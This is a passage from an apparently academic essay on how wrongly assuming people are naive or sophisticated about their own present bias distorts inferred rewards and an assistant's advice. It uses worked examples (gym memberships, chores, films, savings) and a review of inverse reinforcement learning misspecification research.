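The learner concludes that the person doesn't care much about fitness. This looks reasonable because plenty of people don't, whereas explaining the detour required strange tastes. The learner could watch the person walk past the gym a hundred times without seeing anything that contradicts this conclusion.

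Seeing more of the person's decisions can make the learner's estimate worse. Take the noisy sophisticated person, with hyperbolic weights and α = 1, who joins on about 27% of visits and, once a member, exercises about 27% of the time. Suppose the learner knows the weights, α and the fee, and has to infer the effort and the benefit. It correctly infers from the exercise rate that exercising is worth −1 on the day. It infers from the joining rate that joining is worth −1 at the desk, which is the fee alone. If it assumes the person is naive, it concludes that exercising didn't look worthwhile from the desk either, because a naive person would otherwise join more often.

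Both conditions hold only if the benefit is at most 6 and the effort at most 4, but the true values are 30 and 16. A large delayed benefit would make exercise look much better from a distance than up close. The learner has no evidence that this person finds exercise attractive from the desk, so it concludes that the benefit is small.

### Finishing long before the deadline

Sophisticated people sometimes do a job early because they don't trust themselves to do it later. Suppose a job takes effort worth 10, β is 0.9, and each day of delay adds 0.1 to a fee due later. The person must do the job on some day from day 0 to day 24.

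As with the thirty-day chore, the person prefers waiting to acting now only if the fees that build up before the job gets done are below about 1.11. They will therefore accept a delay of up to eleven days. Working backwards from the deadline:

- On days 13 to 23 they would wait for the deadline, which is at most eleven days away.
- On day 12 they would do the job, because waiting would mean a delay of twelve days and 1.2 in fees.
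- On days 1 to 11 they would wait for day 12.
- On day 0 they know that waiting means a delay until day 12, which is again too long, so they do the job at once.

A naive person deciding whether to delay considers only one day's fee. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) gives the condition under which such a person acts at once. If a task has an immediate cost *c* and a fee *k* for each period of delay, the person does so only if (1 − β)*c* is at most β*k*. In this example, a naive person would act on day 0 only if the daily fee were at least 1.11, so a learner that assumes naivety infers a fee at least eleven times the true one.

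If the learner already knows the daily cost, it has to explain the early action by misjudging the effort or β. It can conclude that the effort is at most 0.9, when it is actually 10, or that β is at least 0.99, which would mean that the person has almost no present bias, when they acted early because of it.

The learner can also get comparisons between people wrong. Suppose someone else faces the same job with a fee of 0.25 a day. They will accept a delay of four days, so they would do the job on day 24, 19, 14, 9 or 4, and on day 0 they wait until day 4. Delay costs this person more than it costs the one who finished on day 0, but the learner would conclude the opposite because this person acted later.

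Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, found a related reversal in which a sophisticated person may agree to a task with several steps for one reward but refuse it for a larger one. The larger reward can lead a later self to take a path that an earlier self finds too burdensome.

If the learner assumes that the person who finishes on day 4 is naive, then their waiting on day 0 implies that a day's delay costs at most 1.11, while their acting on day 4 implies that it costs at least 1.11. The learner must conclude that the cost is exactly 1.11, attribute the behavior to noise, or suppose that the costs changed.

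Sophisticated people may even act earlier than someone with no present bias. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a person has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and will miss that day's sports on television. The games are worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. The paper brings a later reward, worth 12 if it is written on Friday and 18 if it is written at the weekend. Without present bias, the person would write on Saturday. With β = 1/2, a sophisticated person knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write on Friday.

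A naive person would wait until Saturday. A learner that assumes naivety must therefore explain why this person did the paper on Friday by concluding that Saturday's college football is worth at least 12 to them, when it is worth 8. The learner can't fix this by adjusting β, because even someone with no present bias would have waited until Saturday.

### Choosing the worst film

Foresight has so far helped the person avoid a worse outcome, but it can hurt them when the reward is immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with the same four films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, but give the person a coupon to see just one. Someone without present bias would wait until week 4 for the Johnny Depp film, worth 13. With β = 1/2, a naive person waits two weeks and then sees the great film, worth 8, because 8 now beats half of 13.

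A sophisticated person can predict that third-Saturday choice. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore get them the great film, worth 4 from that distance, so they would see the good film for 5. On the first Saturday, waiting would get them the good film, worth 2.5, so they see the mediocre one for 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this backward reasoning to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players who expect betrayal in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

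A naive person would see the mediocre film only if every later film were worth 6 or less to them. The learner therefore infers that this person values the great film and the Johnny Depp film at no more than 6 each, when their true values are 8 and 13.

The error grows with the number of films. Suppose there are thirty, each worth 10% more than the one before, and β is 0.9. The sophisticated person sees the first film, because they always value the next one slightly less than the one showing now. The last film is worth about sixteen times as much as the first, but the learner infers that it is worth at most 1.11 times as much.

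Kleinberg and colleagues give a general reason for this gap. In tasks where people collect rewards, a naive person gets at least a fraction β of the best possible total. A learner that assumes naivety will therefore conclude that nobody gets less than that fraction. But a sophisticated person can get an exponentially small fraction of the best total as the task gets longer.

O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking such extreme cases literally. A little uncertainty about one's own future choices might stop some of the unwinding, as it can in the prisoner's dilemma, though they see problems with the comparison.

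The learner can also get the sign of a reward wrong. In another of their examples, a person with β = 1/2 has to do something exactly once in three periods. Acting in the first period brings no reward and costs 1 later. Acting in the second brings 5 now and costs 8 later, and acting in the third brings 1 at no cost. The person would like to wait for the third period but knows they would act in the second, so they act in the first. A naive person would do that only if they valued the third option at −1 or less, so the learner infers a negative value for an option that the person values at 1.

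A second coupon can produce nearly contradictory evidence. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe three rewards worth 6, 11 and 21, again with β = 1/2. A sophisticated person with one coupon takes the first reward. If they have two coupons and must use both, they skip the first reward, because that forces them to take the other two. A learner that assumes naivety infers from the one-coupon choice that neither later reward is worth more than 12. It infers from the two-coupon choice that neither is worth less than 12, so it can fit both choices only by valuing each later reward at exactly 12.

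### Paying to lose an option

A commitment is a step that removes or penalises a person's own later options. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs, which are savings accounts that are hard to spend from before the holiday. They point out that naive people would not pay for these commitments, because they expect to choose well anyway.

Suppose the cinema offers, for a fee, to swap the coupon for one valid only on the last Saturday. A sophisticated person would pay up to 3.5 for this, since it replaces a film worth 3 now with one worth 6.5 from today's point of view. A naive person would pay nothing, because they already expect to see the last film.

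If the person pays 3, the learner can't explain the payment by lowering the value of the earlier films, because a naive person who hates a film expects not to see it. The learner has to infer that the person dislikes *having the option*, and that avoiding it is worth at least 3 to them.

Penalties lead to a similar conclusion. With β = 1/2, a sophisticated person refuses an ordinary gym membership costing 1. But they would accept one costing 3 with a penalty of 2 for missing the workout, because the penalty would get them to exercise. The penalty could never make the membership more attractive to a naive person, so a learner that assumes naivety must conclude that this person values the penalty itself at 2 or more.

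Allowing for noise only slightly helps a naive model explain why someone would give something up to remove an option. In Evans and colleagues' model, even naive planners expect their later choices to be somewhat random, so they would give up a little utility to remove an option they might take by accident. With two options and α = 1, this can justify giving up at most about 0.28 units of utility.

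### When avoidance expresses a real dislike

The learner's explanation is sometimes right. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes people whose preferences stay the same over time but who find resisting temptation unpleasant. Such a person might choose a vegetarian restaurant to avoid seeing hamburgers on the menu, even though they would have ordered the vegetarian dish anyway.

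In this theory, the value of a set of options *A* is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

where *u* is how much the person values an option when it is the only one available, and *v* is how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The cost of self-control is the difference in *v* between the most tempting option and the one they choose.

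Suppose the café has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 0, while the doughnut has a *u* of 6 and a *v* of 3. If the person walks past the shop, they resist the doughnut, because *u* + *v* is 10 for the café and 9 for the doughnut. But resisting lowers the value of the direct route by 3, to 7, so they prefer the detour, which is worth 8. Here the learner is right to infer that passing the shop lowers the direct route's value by at least 2.

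If the doughnut's *v* is 5 instead, the person gives in, and the direct route is worth 11 − 5 = 6, as it was to Beth. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) shows that when the choices are finite and involve no chance, sophisticated present bias is a special case of the paper's theory, one in which people always give in.

A learner that sees somebody take the detour therefore can't tell whether that person dislikes resisting or expects to give in. The table compares five people by how they value each set of options in advance and by what they do if the detour is closed.

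| Person | Café only | Café and doughnut | Doughnut only | If they have to pass the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, β = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 6 | Eats the doughnut |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 6 | Eats the doughnut |
| Finds resisting unpleasant | 10 | 7 | 6 | Goes to the café |
| Overestimates their bias, β = 0.7 but β̂ = 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 6 | Goes to the café |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.5 on three days in four and 1 otherwise | 10 | 7 | 6 | Eats the doughnut on three days in four |

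Everyone except the naive person would take the detour. To tell the other four apart, we need to know both how they rank the sets and what they do when they can't avoid the shop.

Behaviour at the shop isn't enough to identify a sophisticated person, because someone who overestimates their own bias also resists. Kleinberg and colleagues analyse such people, who go to extra trouble to avoid a temptation they could easily have resisted.

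The ranking isn't enough either. Gul and Pesendorfer treat a preference for the café alone over both options, and for both over the doughnut alone, as a sign of costly self-control. But a person who gives in only on some days can have the same ranking. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, prove that when people are uncertain how tempted they will be, any ranking of sets that costly self-control can explain can also be explained by people sometimes giving in. They also show that combining choices between sets with choices from them can distinguish the two theories.

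In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) collected both kinds of choice in a laboratory. Participants did a tedious task for money and could give up some of their earnings to read a sensational story from someone in the room. Toussaert asked them to rank having the choice to read the story, being unable to read it and having to read it. A random procedure then gave the choice to some participants who had asked not to have it.

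Between 23% and 36% of participants, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, had the ranking that suggests self-control that takes effort. Only 2.5% had the ranking that standard present bias predicts. Nearly everyone in the first group expected to resist, which counts against the idea that they gave in at random. Only one of them read the story when they faced the choice.

In this experiment, a learner that treated avoidance as a real dislike would usually have been right. But the temptation was mild and most people resisted it, so the results are weaker evidence about temptations that people often give in to, such as cigarettes.

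Outside the laboratory, we rarely see what people do when they face an option they wanted to avoid. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest looking at limits on people's choices that don't change what they do. Suppose a government requires people to put a small amount into a pension, and a person already saves more than that. Someone with sophisticated present bias gains nothing from the rule, because they can still spend the rest of their savings, but someone who finds resisting temptation unpleasant may gain, because they have less money that they could be tempted to spend.

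In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, these two people would consume the same amounts in every period, so a learner could not tell them apart by their spending and saving and would need to observe whether each of them wanted the rule.

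## How large are the errors, and when do they disappear?

Some of the errors so far were small, such as inferring a fitness benefit of at most 27 when the true value was 30. Others were much larger, such as underestimating a daily cost 27-fold. The size of the error depends more on whether a wrong forecast affects a single choice or a chain of them than on the strength of the person's bias. The 27-fold error came from someone with only a mild bias (a β of 0.9).

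### A single forecast

The gym member in the earlier examples faced the same effort every time, so they expected either to go or not to go. Suppose instead that the effort varies. Someone can buy a pass for one workout next week. The effort *c* could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and they find out on the day. The benefit *b*, which is at most 1, comes later. The gym also charges a flat fee later, whether they go or not. (This model is derived here, not taken from a published paper.)

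On the day, the person goes if *c* is below β*b*, so the share of passes they use is *A* = β*b*. When they buy the pass, they expect to go if *c* is below β̂*b*. The effort, the benefit and the fee are all still in the future, so β shrinks them equally and drops out. The highest fee they will accept is therefore the net benefit they expect from going:

$$W = \int_0^{\hat\beta b} (b - c)\,dc = b^2\hat\beta\left(1 - \frac{\hat\beta}{2}\right)$$

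Suppose the learner has seen enough purchases to know *A* and *W*, and has to infer *b* and β. If it assumes sophistication, it takes the person to have known that they would use a share *A* of their passes. Then *W* = *bA* − *A*²/2, which gives *b* = *W*/*A* + *A*/2. If it assumes naivety, it sets β̂ to 1, so *W* = *b*²/2 and *b* = √(2*W*). Here is what it infers about three people who all have a *b* of 0.8 and a β of 0.5:

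| Person | Share of passes used | Highest fee accepted | *b* if assumed sophisticated | *b* if assumed naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (β̂ = 1) | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Partially naive (β̂ = 0.75) | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| Sophisticated (β̂ = 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The naive person pays a lot for passes that they mostly don't use. If a learner assumes they foresaw this, it will infer that the few workouts they do are very valuable to them. The sophisticated person pays less because they expect to skip many workouts that would have been worth doing. If a learner assumes they expected to do all of those workouts, it will infer that they don't value exercise much.

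Neither assumption is right for the partially naive person, but assuming naivety comes much closer. When β is 0.5, it gives the smaller error for anyone whose β̂ is above about 0.6, that is, anyone who foresees less than about four fifths of their bias.

For a fully naive person taken for sophisticated, the learner multiplies the true benefit by (1/β + β)/2. For a sophisticated person taken for naive, it multiplies it by √(β(2 − β)). These factors are easier to interpret in another form:

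$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\beta} + \beta\right) = 1 + \frac{(1-\beta)^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \sqrt{\beta(2-\beta)} = \sqrt{1 - (1-\beta)^2}$$

For mild biases, both errors shrink roughly in proportion to the square of 1 − β. At β = 0.5, the learner's estimate is 25% too high or 13% too low. At β = 0.7, it is about 6% too high or 5% too low, and at β = 0.9, it is about 0.5% too high or too low.

The square appears because a milder bias reduces both the share of days on which naive and sophisticated people make different forecasts and the average net benefit of a workout on those days. Their forecasts differ only when the effort is between β*b* and *b*, which happens on a share (1 − β)*b* of all days. A workout on those days is only just worth doing, with an average net benefit of (1 − β)*b*/2. Multiplying the share by the average benefit gives the difference between the fees the two people will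 pay, which is 0.08 in the example.

A learner that already knows β always infers *b* correctly, because attendance alone gives *b* = *A*/β whatever the learner assumes about self-awareness. But if it mistakes the naive person for a sophisticated one, it can explain the fee only by inferring that they get 0.08 from simply owning a pass. If it makes the opposite mistake, it has to infer an equally large dislike of owning one.

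The errors are this small because the effort varies smoothly. If every workout took the same effort, a tiny difference between β̂ and β could change the person's forecast from always going to never going.

### Thirty forecasts in a row

In the thirty-day chore, β was also 0.9, but the learner's estimate of the daily cost was 27 times too low. All thirty forecasts are about the same job, and the costs of the wrong ones add up. Each pass has its own fee, so buying thirty passes gives the learner thirty separate estimates, each off by half a percent.

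Suppose the job takes effort *c* and each day of delay costs *f*. A naive person waits if one day's fee is below *c*(1 − β)/β. A sophisticated person accepts a delay of *k* days only if the *k* fees total less than that amount. If a learner sees a naive person delay *k* days and assumes the person is sophisticated, the true fee can therefore be up to *k* times the highest fee the learner considers possible.

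This ratio depends on the number of days, not on β, so a weaker bias doesn't reduce the learner's proportional error, although the person then delays only when the daily fee is lower. With β = 0.99 and a fee of 0.1 a day, a naive person still waits all thirty days to do a job with effort 10, because 0.99 × 10.1 is just below 10. A learner that assumes sophistication then infers a fee below 0.0034, about thirty times too low.

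O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a related result about how much a small bias can hurt a person. They cap the size of any single reward or cost, so nobody can lose more than twice that cap in long-run reward. When the costs of a task are immediate, a sophisticated person's largest possible loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, but a naive person can lose nearly the maximum at any β below 1 if the task gives them enough chances to delay. The result is reversed when the rewards are immediate, because the naive person makes only one decision to take a reward too early, while the sophisticated person can move step by step to a much worse choice.

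In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin put the maximum loss from a single lapse at (1 − β)/β times the cost of the task. For the chore, this limit is 1.11. A learner that assumes sophistication applies the same limit to the total loss from thirty days of delay, as if the whole delay were a single lapse.

The thirty films from the previous section show the reversal for immediate rewards. Each film is worth 10% more than the one before, and β is 0.9. A sophisticated person sees the first film, and a learner that assumes naivety then underestimates the last film's value by a factor of about 14. A naive person waits until the second-to-last film and sees it, because at that point the last film is worth only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much to them. A learner that assumes sophistication and has to infer this film's value concludes that it is worth at least 1.11 times the one before.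 The true figure is 1.10, so the error is about 1%.

| Example, with β = 0.9 | Naive person taken for sophisticated | Sophisticated person taken for naive |
|---|---|---|
| Workout passes | Benefit 0.6% too high | Benefit 0.5% too low |
| Daily chore | Cost of delay at least 27 times too low | Cost of delay at least 11 times too high |
| Thirty films | Value of the chosen film at least 1% too high | Value of the last film at least 14 times too low |

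The 11-fold error comes from the sophisticated person who did a job long before its deadline. It shows that the learner can be badly wrong even when the person loses nothing.

### A little naivety

In the workout-pass example, the learner's error grows gradually as the person becomes more naive. If β is 0.9 and β̂ is 0.91, a learner that assumes sophistication overestimates the benefit by about 0.1%. But in the thirty-day chore example, the same person waits all month, and the learner makes the full 27-fold error.

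This jump follows from a rule in O'Donoghue and Rabin's work on partial naivety. A person delays forever if they expect their future selves to tolerate at least one day less delay than they tolerate now, though in the chore example the deadline eventually stops them. Someone with a β of 0.9 tolerates a one-day delay to the chore. With a β̂ of 0.905, they correctly expect to do the same in future, so they behave like a sophisticated person. Once β̂ passes 10/11, they expect to tolerate no delay, and the learner's error jumps from zero to 27-fold.

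Sarver's point that even a tiny gap between β̂ and β matters in some task also applies to endless procrastination. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for any β̂ above β, there is some set of tasks that the person will put off forever. So knowing that someone is nearly sophisticated doesn't limit the learner's error unless we also know what tasks they face.

Higher stakes don't necessarily reduce the error. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that someone might join a company pension plan immediately if it offered a single investment, but procrastinate if it offered several, because they keep planning to work out which is best. They also show that making every option more valuable can cause procrastination, because the person then plans something more ambitious that takes more effort. A sophisticated person would put off acting forever only if no option was worth the effort. A learner that assumes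 sophistication can therefore infer that someone doesn't care about their pension when they have delayed joining because they want to choose well.

### Saving, where the error can vanish

In some problems, the forecast doesn't change what the person does. In the best-known case, Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated people save the same share of their wealth if their utility is the logarithm of what they spend.

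Suppose a person has 1 unit of wealth to spend over three periods, with no interest and δ = 1. They spend *x* now and expect their next self to spend a share *m* of what is left. The value of this to them now is

$$\log x + \beta\big[\log(m(1-x)) + \log((1-m)(1-x))\big] = \log x + 2\beta\log(1-x) + \beta\log(m(1-m))$$

The forecast *m* appears only in the last term, which doesn't depend on *x*, so the forecast can't affect how much the person spends now. The best choice is *x* = 1/(1 + 2β), which is one half if β is 0.5. The naive person then plans to spend a quarter in each of the remaining periods, while the sophisticated person knows they will spend a third and then a sixth. Both actually spend a half, a third and a sixth over the three periods. A learner that sees this spending infers a β of 0.5 whether it assumes the person is naive or sophisticated.

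However, the two people would behave differently if a bank offered to lock their savings into two equal payments. The sophisticated person would give up as much as 5.7% of their savings for this, and the naive person would give up nothing. So even in this case, a wrong assumption about self-awareness is harmless only if the learner's data contain only ordinary spending.

In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) extend Pollak's result to utility functions with a curvature θ. The higher θ is, the more the person wants to spend similar amounts in every period, and θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. They prove that sophisticated people save at least as large a share of their wealth as naive people if θ is above 1, and at most as large a share if θ is below 1. This holds for any number of periods and any pattern of discounting, so it doesn't require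 present bias.

Applying their formulas to the three-period example, again with β = 0.5, shows how far off the learner would be if it knew θ and inferred β from spending in the first period:

| θ | Naive person spends | Sophisticated person spends | β inferred if the naive person is assumed sophisticated | β inferred if the sophisticated person is assumed naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 69.0% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
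| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 41.4% | 41.1% | 0.48 | 0.52 |

These errors are small, but their direction depends on whether θ is above or below 1, and economists disagree about which it is. The estimates that Groneck and colleagues cite run from about 0.5 in finance to 2 or more in macroeconomics. So we can't say in general whether mistaking a sophisticated saver for a naive one makes the saver look more or less patient.

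The gap can also be larger over a whole lifetime. In Groneck and colleagues' simulation with θ = 2, spending by the two kinds of people differs by 0.8% at the start of life and by 1.4% in the opposite direction at the end. The differences are much larger with θ = 0.5.

The exact match at θ = 1 still holds when investment returns are risky, but Groneck and colleagues show that it can fail when future wages are uncertain. If the uncertain income comes in the last of three periods, the share that the middle self spends depends on how much wealth they inherit. A sophisticated person can therefore influence that share by saving more or less now, but a naive person sees no reason to. If the uncertain income comes only in the middle period, the two still save the same amount.

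### General results on wrong models

A few papers analyze how much a wrong observation model can distort inferred rewards in general. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. They measure the model's error as the distance between its predicted action probabilities and the person's real ones.

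In any problem with continuous actions, even an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the model can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of the largest possible. Hong and colleagues prove this by constructing a person who is unusually likely to take exactly the actions that appear in the data, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result assumes, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. The expected squared error is then at most proportional to the average difference between the predicted and actual action probabilities. Experiments showed a similar pattern in simulated grid worlds and in a moon-landing game with recordings of ten human players.

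This doesn't rule out the 27-fold error, because the bound is based on behaviour, and a small change in β̂ can change behaviour a lot. In the chore, a person with a β̂ of 0.905 does the job at once, while one with a β̂ of 0.91 waits all month. Hong and colleagues do link behaviour to the size of one bias, which they call myopia, but they represent it as a lower exponential discount factor. Someone with that bias never reverses their preferences and has no reversals to foresee, so the result doesn't cover self-awareness.

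Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a wrong model does no harm. They call a model robust to a particular mistake if every reward function the learner could infer is equivalent to the true one. One of their tests for equivalence is whether the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that a model that works when it is correct is robust to a mistake only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward function equivalent to their own.

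The gym member who joins and goes home fails this test. A sophisticated person would behave that way only if they didn't mind paying the fee, and such a person would rank joining without exercising at least as high as staying away. The buyer of workout passes with a β of 0.9 also fails, because even a half-percent error in the benefit can change the order of two nearly equal policies. Failing the test therefore doesn't show whether an error is half a percent or 27-fold.

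Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this approach is blunt, and in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they replace it with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 only when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. They object to the squared error that Hong and colleagues use, because doubling every reward produces a large error without changing any ranking. Two reward functions with tiny values can also have a very small squared error and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

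They then call a model robust up to a given distance if the learner's inferred reward is never further than that from the truth and the model can explain anything the person might do. A naive model fails the second condition if the rewards can't include a liking for penalties or a dislike of having options, because it then can't explain why someone would pay for a commitment. The logarithmic saver also falls outside the definition, because both models predict the same spending and so neither is misspecified for that behaviour.

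Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Hong and colleagues get a more optimistic bound by assuming certain things about how people respond to rewards, and that the data would identify a unique reward function under the right model. Skalse and Abate don't make these assumptions, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

The standard models that Skalse and Abate analyse in these two papers all use exponential discounting, under which self-awareness makes no difference. Their definitions could be used to compare a naive model with a sophisticated one, but their theorems about the standard models don't make that comparison. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both wrong models and how much a learner can infer with a correct one. In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse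 and Abate do include naive and sophisticated planners, but they study what a learner can infer when it knows which kind it is observing.

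## How do these errors reach an assistant's recommendations?

To give good advice, an assistant has to know what a person values and what they will do with the advice. A wrong assumption about self-awareness can lead it to misjudge either one. If it infers the wrong rewards, it will recommend whatever scores best on them. Even if it has the right rewards, perhaps because the person stated them, it may misjudge whether the person will follow through.

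Except where they name a source, the calculations below are new extensions of the earlier examples.

### Acting on the wrong rewards

A learner that assumes sophistication infers that the naive person who joined the gym and went home likes buying memberships. An assistant using the learner's estimates will therefore keep suggesting other gyms to join, though each membership has a long-run reward of −1.

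The assistant does jobs in the wrong order for the naive person who put off the thirty-day chore. Suppose the same chore comes up again, and the assistant can now do one job a day itself. It also has ten small errands to do, each of which loses 0.1 for every day it is delayed. Doing the chore first would delay all ten errands by a day, for a total loss of 1. Doing the errands first would delay the chore by ten days, for a loss of 10. But the assistant has inferred that the ten-day delay would lose less than 0.37 in total, so it leaves the chore until last, and the person ends up 9 worse off.

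Beth, the sophisticated walker who took a detour around the doughnut shop, has the opposite problem. If the learner has inferred that she enjoys longer walks, the assistant will send her the long way even on days when the shop is shut, and she will get 8 instead of 10.

If the learner has instead inferred that Beth dislikes passing an open doughnut shop, its advice is right on both kinds of day, but for the wrong reason. The error leads to bad advice when the detour is closed. Suppose a second café, worth 7, stands on another street. If the assistant estimates her dislike of the shop at 2, it values the direct route at 10 − 2 = 8 and recommends it. On that route, Beth would eat the doughnut, worth 6. She knows this and may refuse the advice, but the assistant will then infer that she dislikes the shop even more than it had estimated.

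The sophisticated person who never joined the gym may get no advice about it. With β = 1/2, following through would have a long-run reward of 13, and a plan that held them to the workout would secure it. But a learner that assumes naivety infers that following through is worth at most 1, so the assistant has no reason to mention the plan if the effort of arranging it outweighs a reward of 1.

Some errors in the inferred rewards make an assistant's advice only slightly worse. For the naive buyer of workout passes with a β of 0.5, the learner put the benefit of a workout at 1.00 instead of 0.80. If an assistant used this estimate to decide each day whether the buyer should exercise, and the buyer always obeyed, it would send them on every day when the effort is below 1.00, although only days below 0.80 are worthwhile. The extra workouts would fall on a fifth of all days and lose 0.1 each on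 average, so the mistake would lower the buyer's average net benefit by 0.02 a day, from the 0.32 that choosing the right days would bring.

In this example, the loss is half the square of the error in the benefit. At β = 0.9 it falls to about 0.00001 a day, because the advice changes only on days when going and staying at home are almost equally good. Wrongly inferring that the person likes memberships does more damage, because the assistant then recommends something with no benefit to offset its cost.

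### A simulated agent that eats doughnuts

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, tested how standard reward inference handles a simulated agent with a self-control problem. The agent combines an impulsive "system 1" with a deliberate "system 2". System 1 values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. System 2 makes the choices, but overruling system 1 lowers system 2's payoff by five times the value system 1 gives up.

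If both snacks are within reach, the smoothie is worth 1 − 5 = −4 to system 2, where 5 is the penalty for overruling system 1. The doughnut is worth −1, so the agent eats the doughnut. System 1 has a discount factor of 0.6 per step and system 2 has one of 0.99. When the agent chooses a snack for two steps ahead, the smoothie's advantage before the penalty therefore shrinks only from 2 to 1.96, while the penalty shrinks from 5 to 1.8, so the agent chooses the smoothie.

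Peysakhovich put such agents in a grid containing a doughnut and kale. Agents that started in a far corner walked around the doughnut to reach the kale, but agents that started near the doughnut ate it. The learning algorithms received 50 noisy paths from starting points across the grid, along with the true discount rates. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that the agents liked doughnuts, because it assumes a single reward function and exponential discounting, and under those assumptions nothing else could explain why agents that started near a doughnut ate it.

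A designer who trusted this result would give the agent a doughnut rather than nothing. That would lower the agent's utility from 0 to −1 by system 2's values, which Peysakhovich treats as the agent's true goals. Peysakhovich argues this from the inferred rewards and did not simulate an assistant making the offer. Models with the right two-system structure correctly inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts.

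These agents have two sets of tastes, whereas a present-biased person, as defined here, has one set of rewards and gives extra weight to the present. Peysakhovich also uses "naive" and "sophisticated" differently, to describe whether system 1 foresees that system 2 will overrule it later. The agents with a naive system 1 kept further from the doughnut than the others did, which is more like Beth's behaviour than a naive walker's.

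Peysakhovich also fitted each two-system model to data from the other kind of agent. The naive model inferred the sophisticated agents' preferences incorrectly, but the sophisticated model recovered the order of the naive agents' preferences. These results don't show that assuming sophistication is safer for present-biased people, because nothing in the experiment corresponds to β̂.

### Right about the rewards, wrong about the response

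Now suppose the assistant knows the true rewards and β. The best plan at the gym is to join and exercise, but that may not be the best advice.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) analyses recommendations to people who follow them only some of the time. In the special case where a person either follows the whole plan or ignores all of it, the best advice is the best plan, however likely they are to follow it. If someone had a 30% chance of following the whole gym plan and otherwise stayed away, the advice would bring them 3.9 on average.

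A naive present-biased person does the easy part of the plan and skips the hard part, which leaves them worse off than if they had ignored the whole plan.

An assistant could instead offer a commitment. Suppose the gym sells an ordinary membership for 1 and a binding one, which prevents skipping the workout, for 3. At the desk, with β = 1/2, the binding membership is worth −3 + ½(−16 + 30) = 4 to both people. The ordinary one looks worth 6 to the naive person and −1 to the sophisticated one. The table gives the long-run reward from each possible offer.

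| What the assistant offers | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary membership only | Joins, then goes home: −1 | Stays away: 0 |
| A choice of ordinary or binding | Takes the ordinary one, then goes home: −1 | Takes the binding one and exercises: 11 |
| Binding membership only | Takes it and exercises: 11 | Takes it and exercises: 11 |

If the assistant assumes that the person is sophisticated, it expects a value of 11 whether or not it includes the ordinary membership, so it may as well offer both memberships. Having that choice leaves a naive person 12 worse off. They would have accepted the binding one on its own, since they expected to exercise anyway, but they see no reason to pay extra for it when the ordinary one is available.

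Making the commitment free might not help either. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that if people don't bind themselves when they are indifferent, being able to commit never changes what naive people do.

Some evidence from borrowers fits this pattern. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) compares mandatory structured repayments with optional ones. Few borrowers chose the structure when it was optional, yet it benefited even those who did not choose it. Naive present bias would explain both findings. But the survey measured present bias only through hypothetical choices between payments at different dates, and its data could not distinguish naive borrowers from sophisticated ones, so the study could not test whether the few who chose structure were sophisticated.

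Taking the ordinary membership off the list helps someone by changing their options. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies this kind of help mathematically. A teacher or platform edits a network of tasks, for instance by removing distractions or adding shortcuts, so that a present-biased agent completes the important ones. Choosing the right edits requires predicting which path the agent will take afterwards, and that can depend on how the agent expects itself to behave.

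### Unneeded deadlines and unwanted freedom

An assistant that mistakes a sophisticated person for a naive one can also do harm even when it knows their rewards. In the thirty-day chore, it expects the person to wait until the last day and pay 30 in fees, so it sets a deadline of tomorrow. That deadline would help a naive person greatly by cutting their fees from 30 to 1.

Without a deadline, a sophisticated person would have done the job today, because they knew that waiting would delay it by two days, which was too long. A deadline of tomorrow shortens that delay to one day, which they accept, so they finish a day *later* and are worse off by 1.

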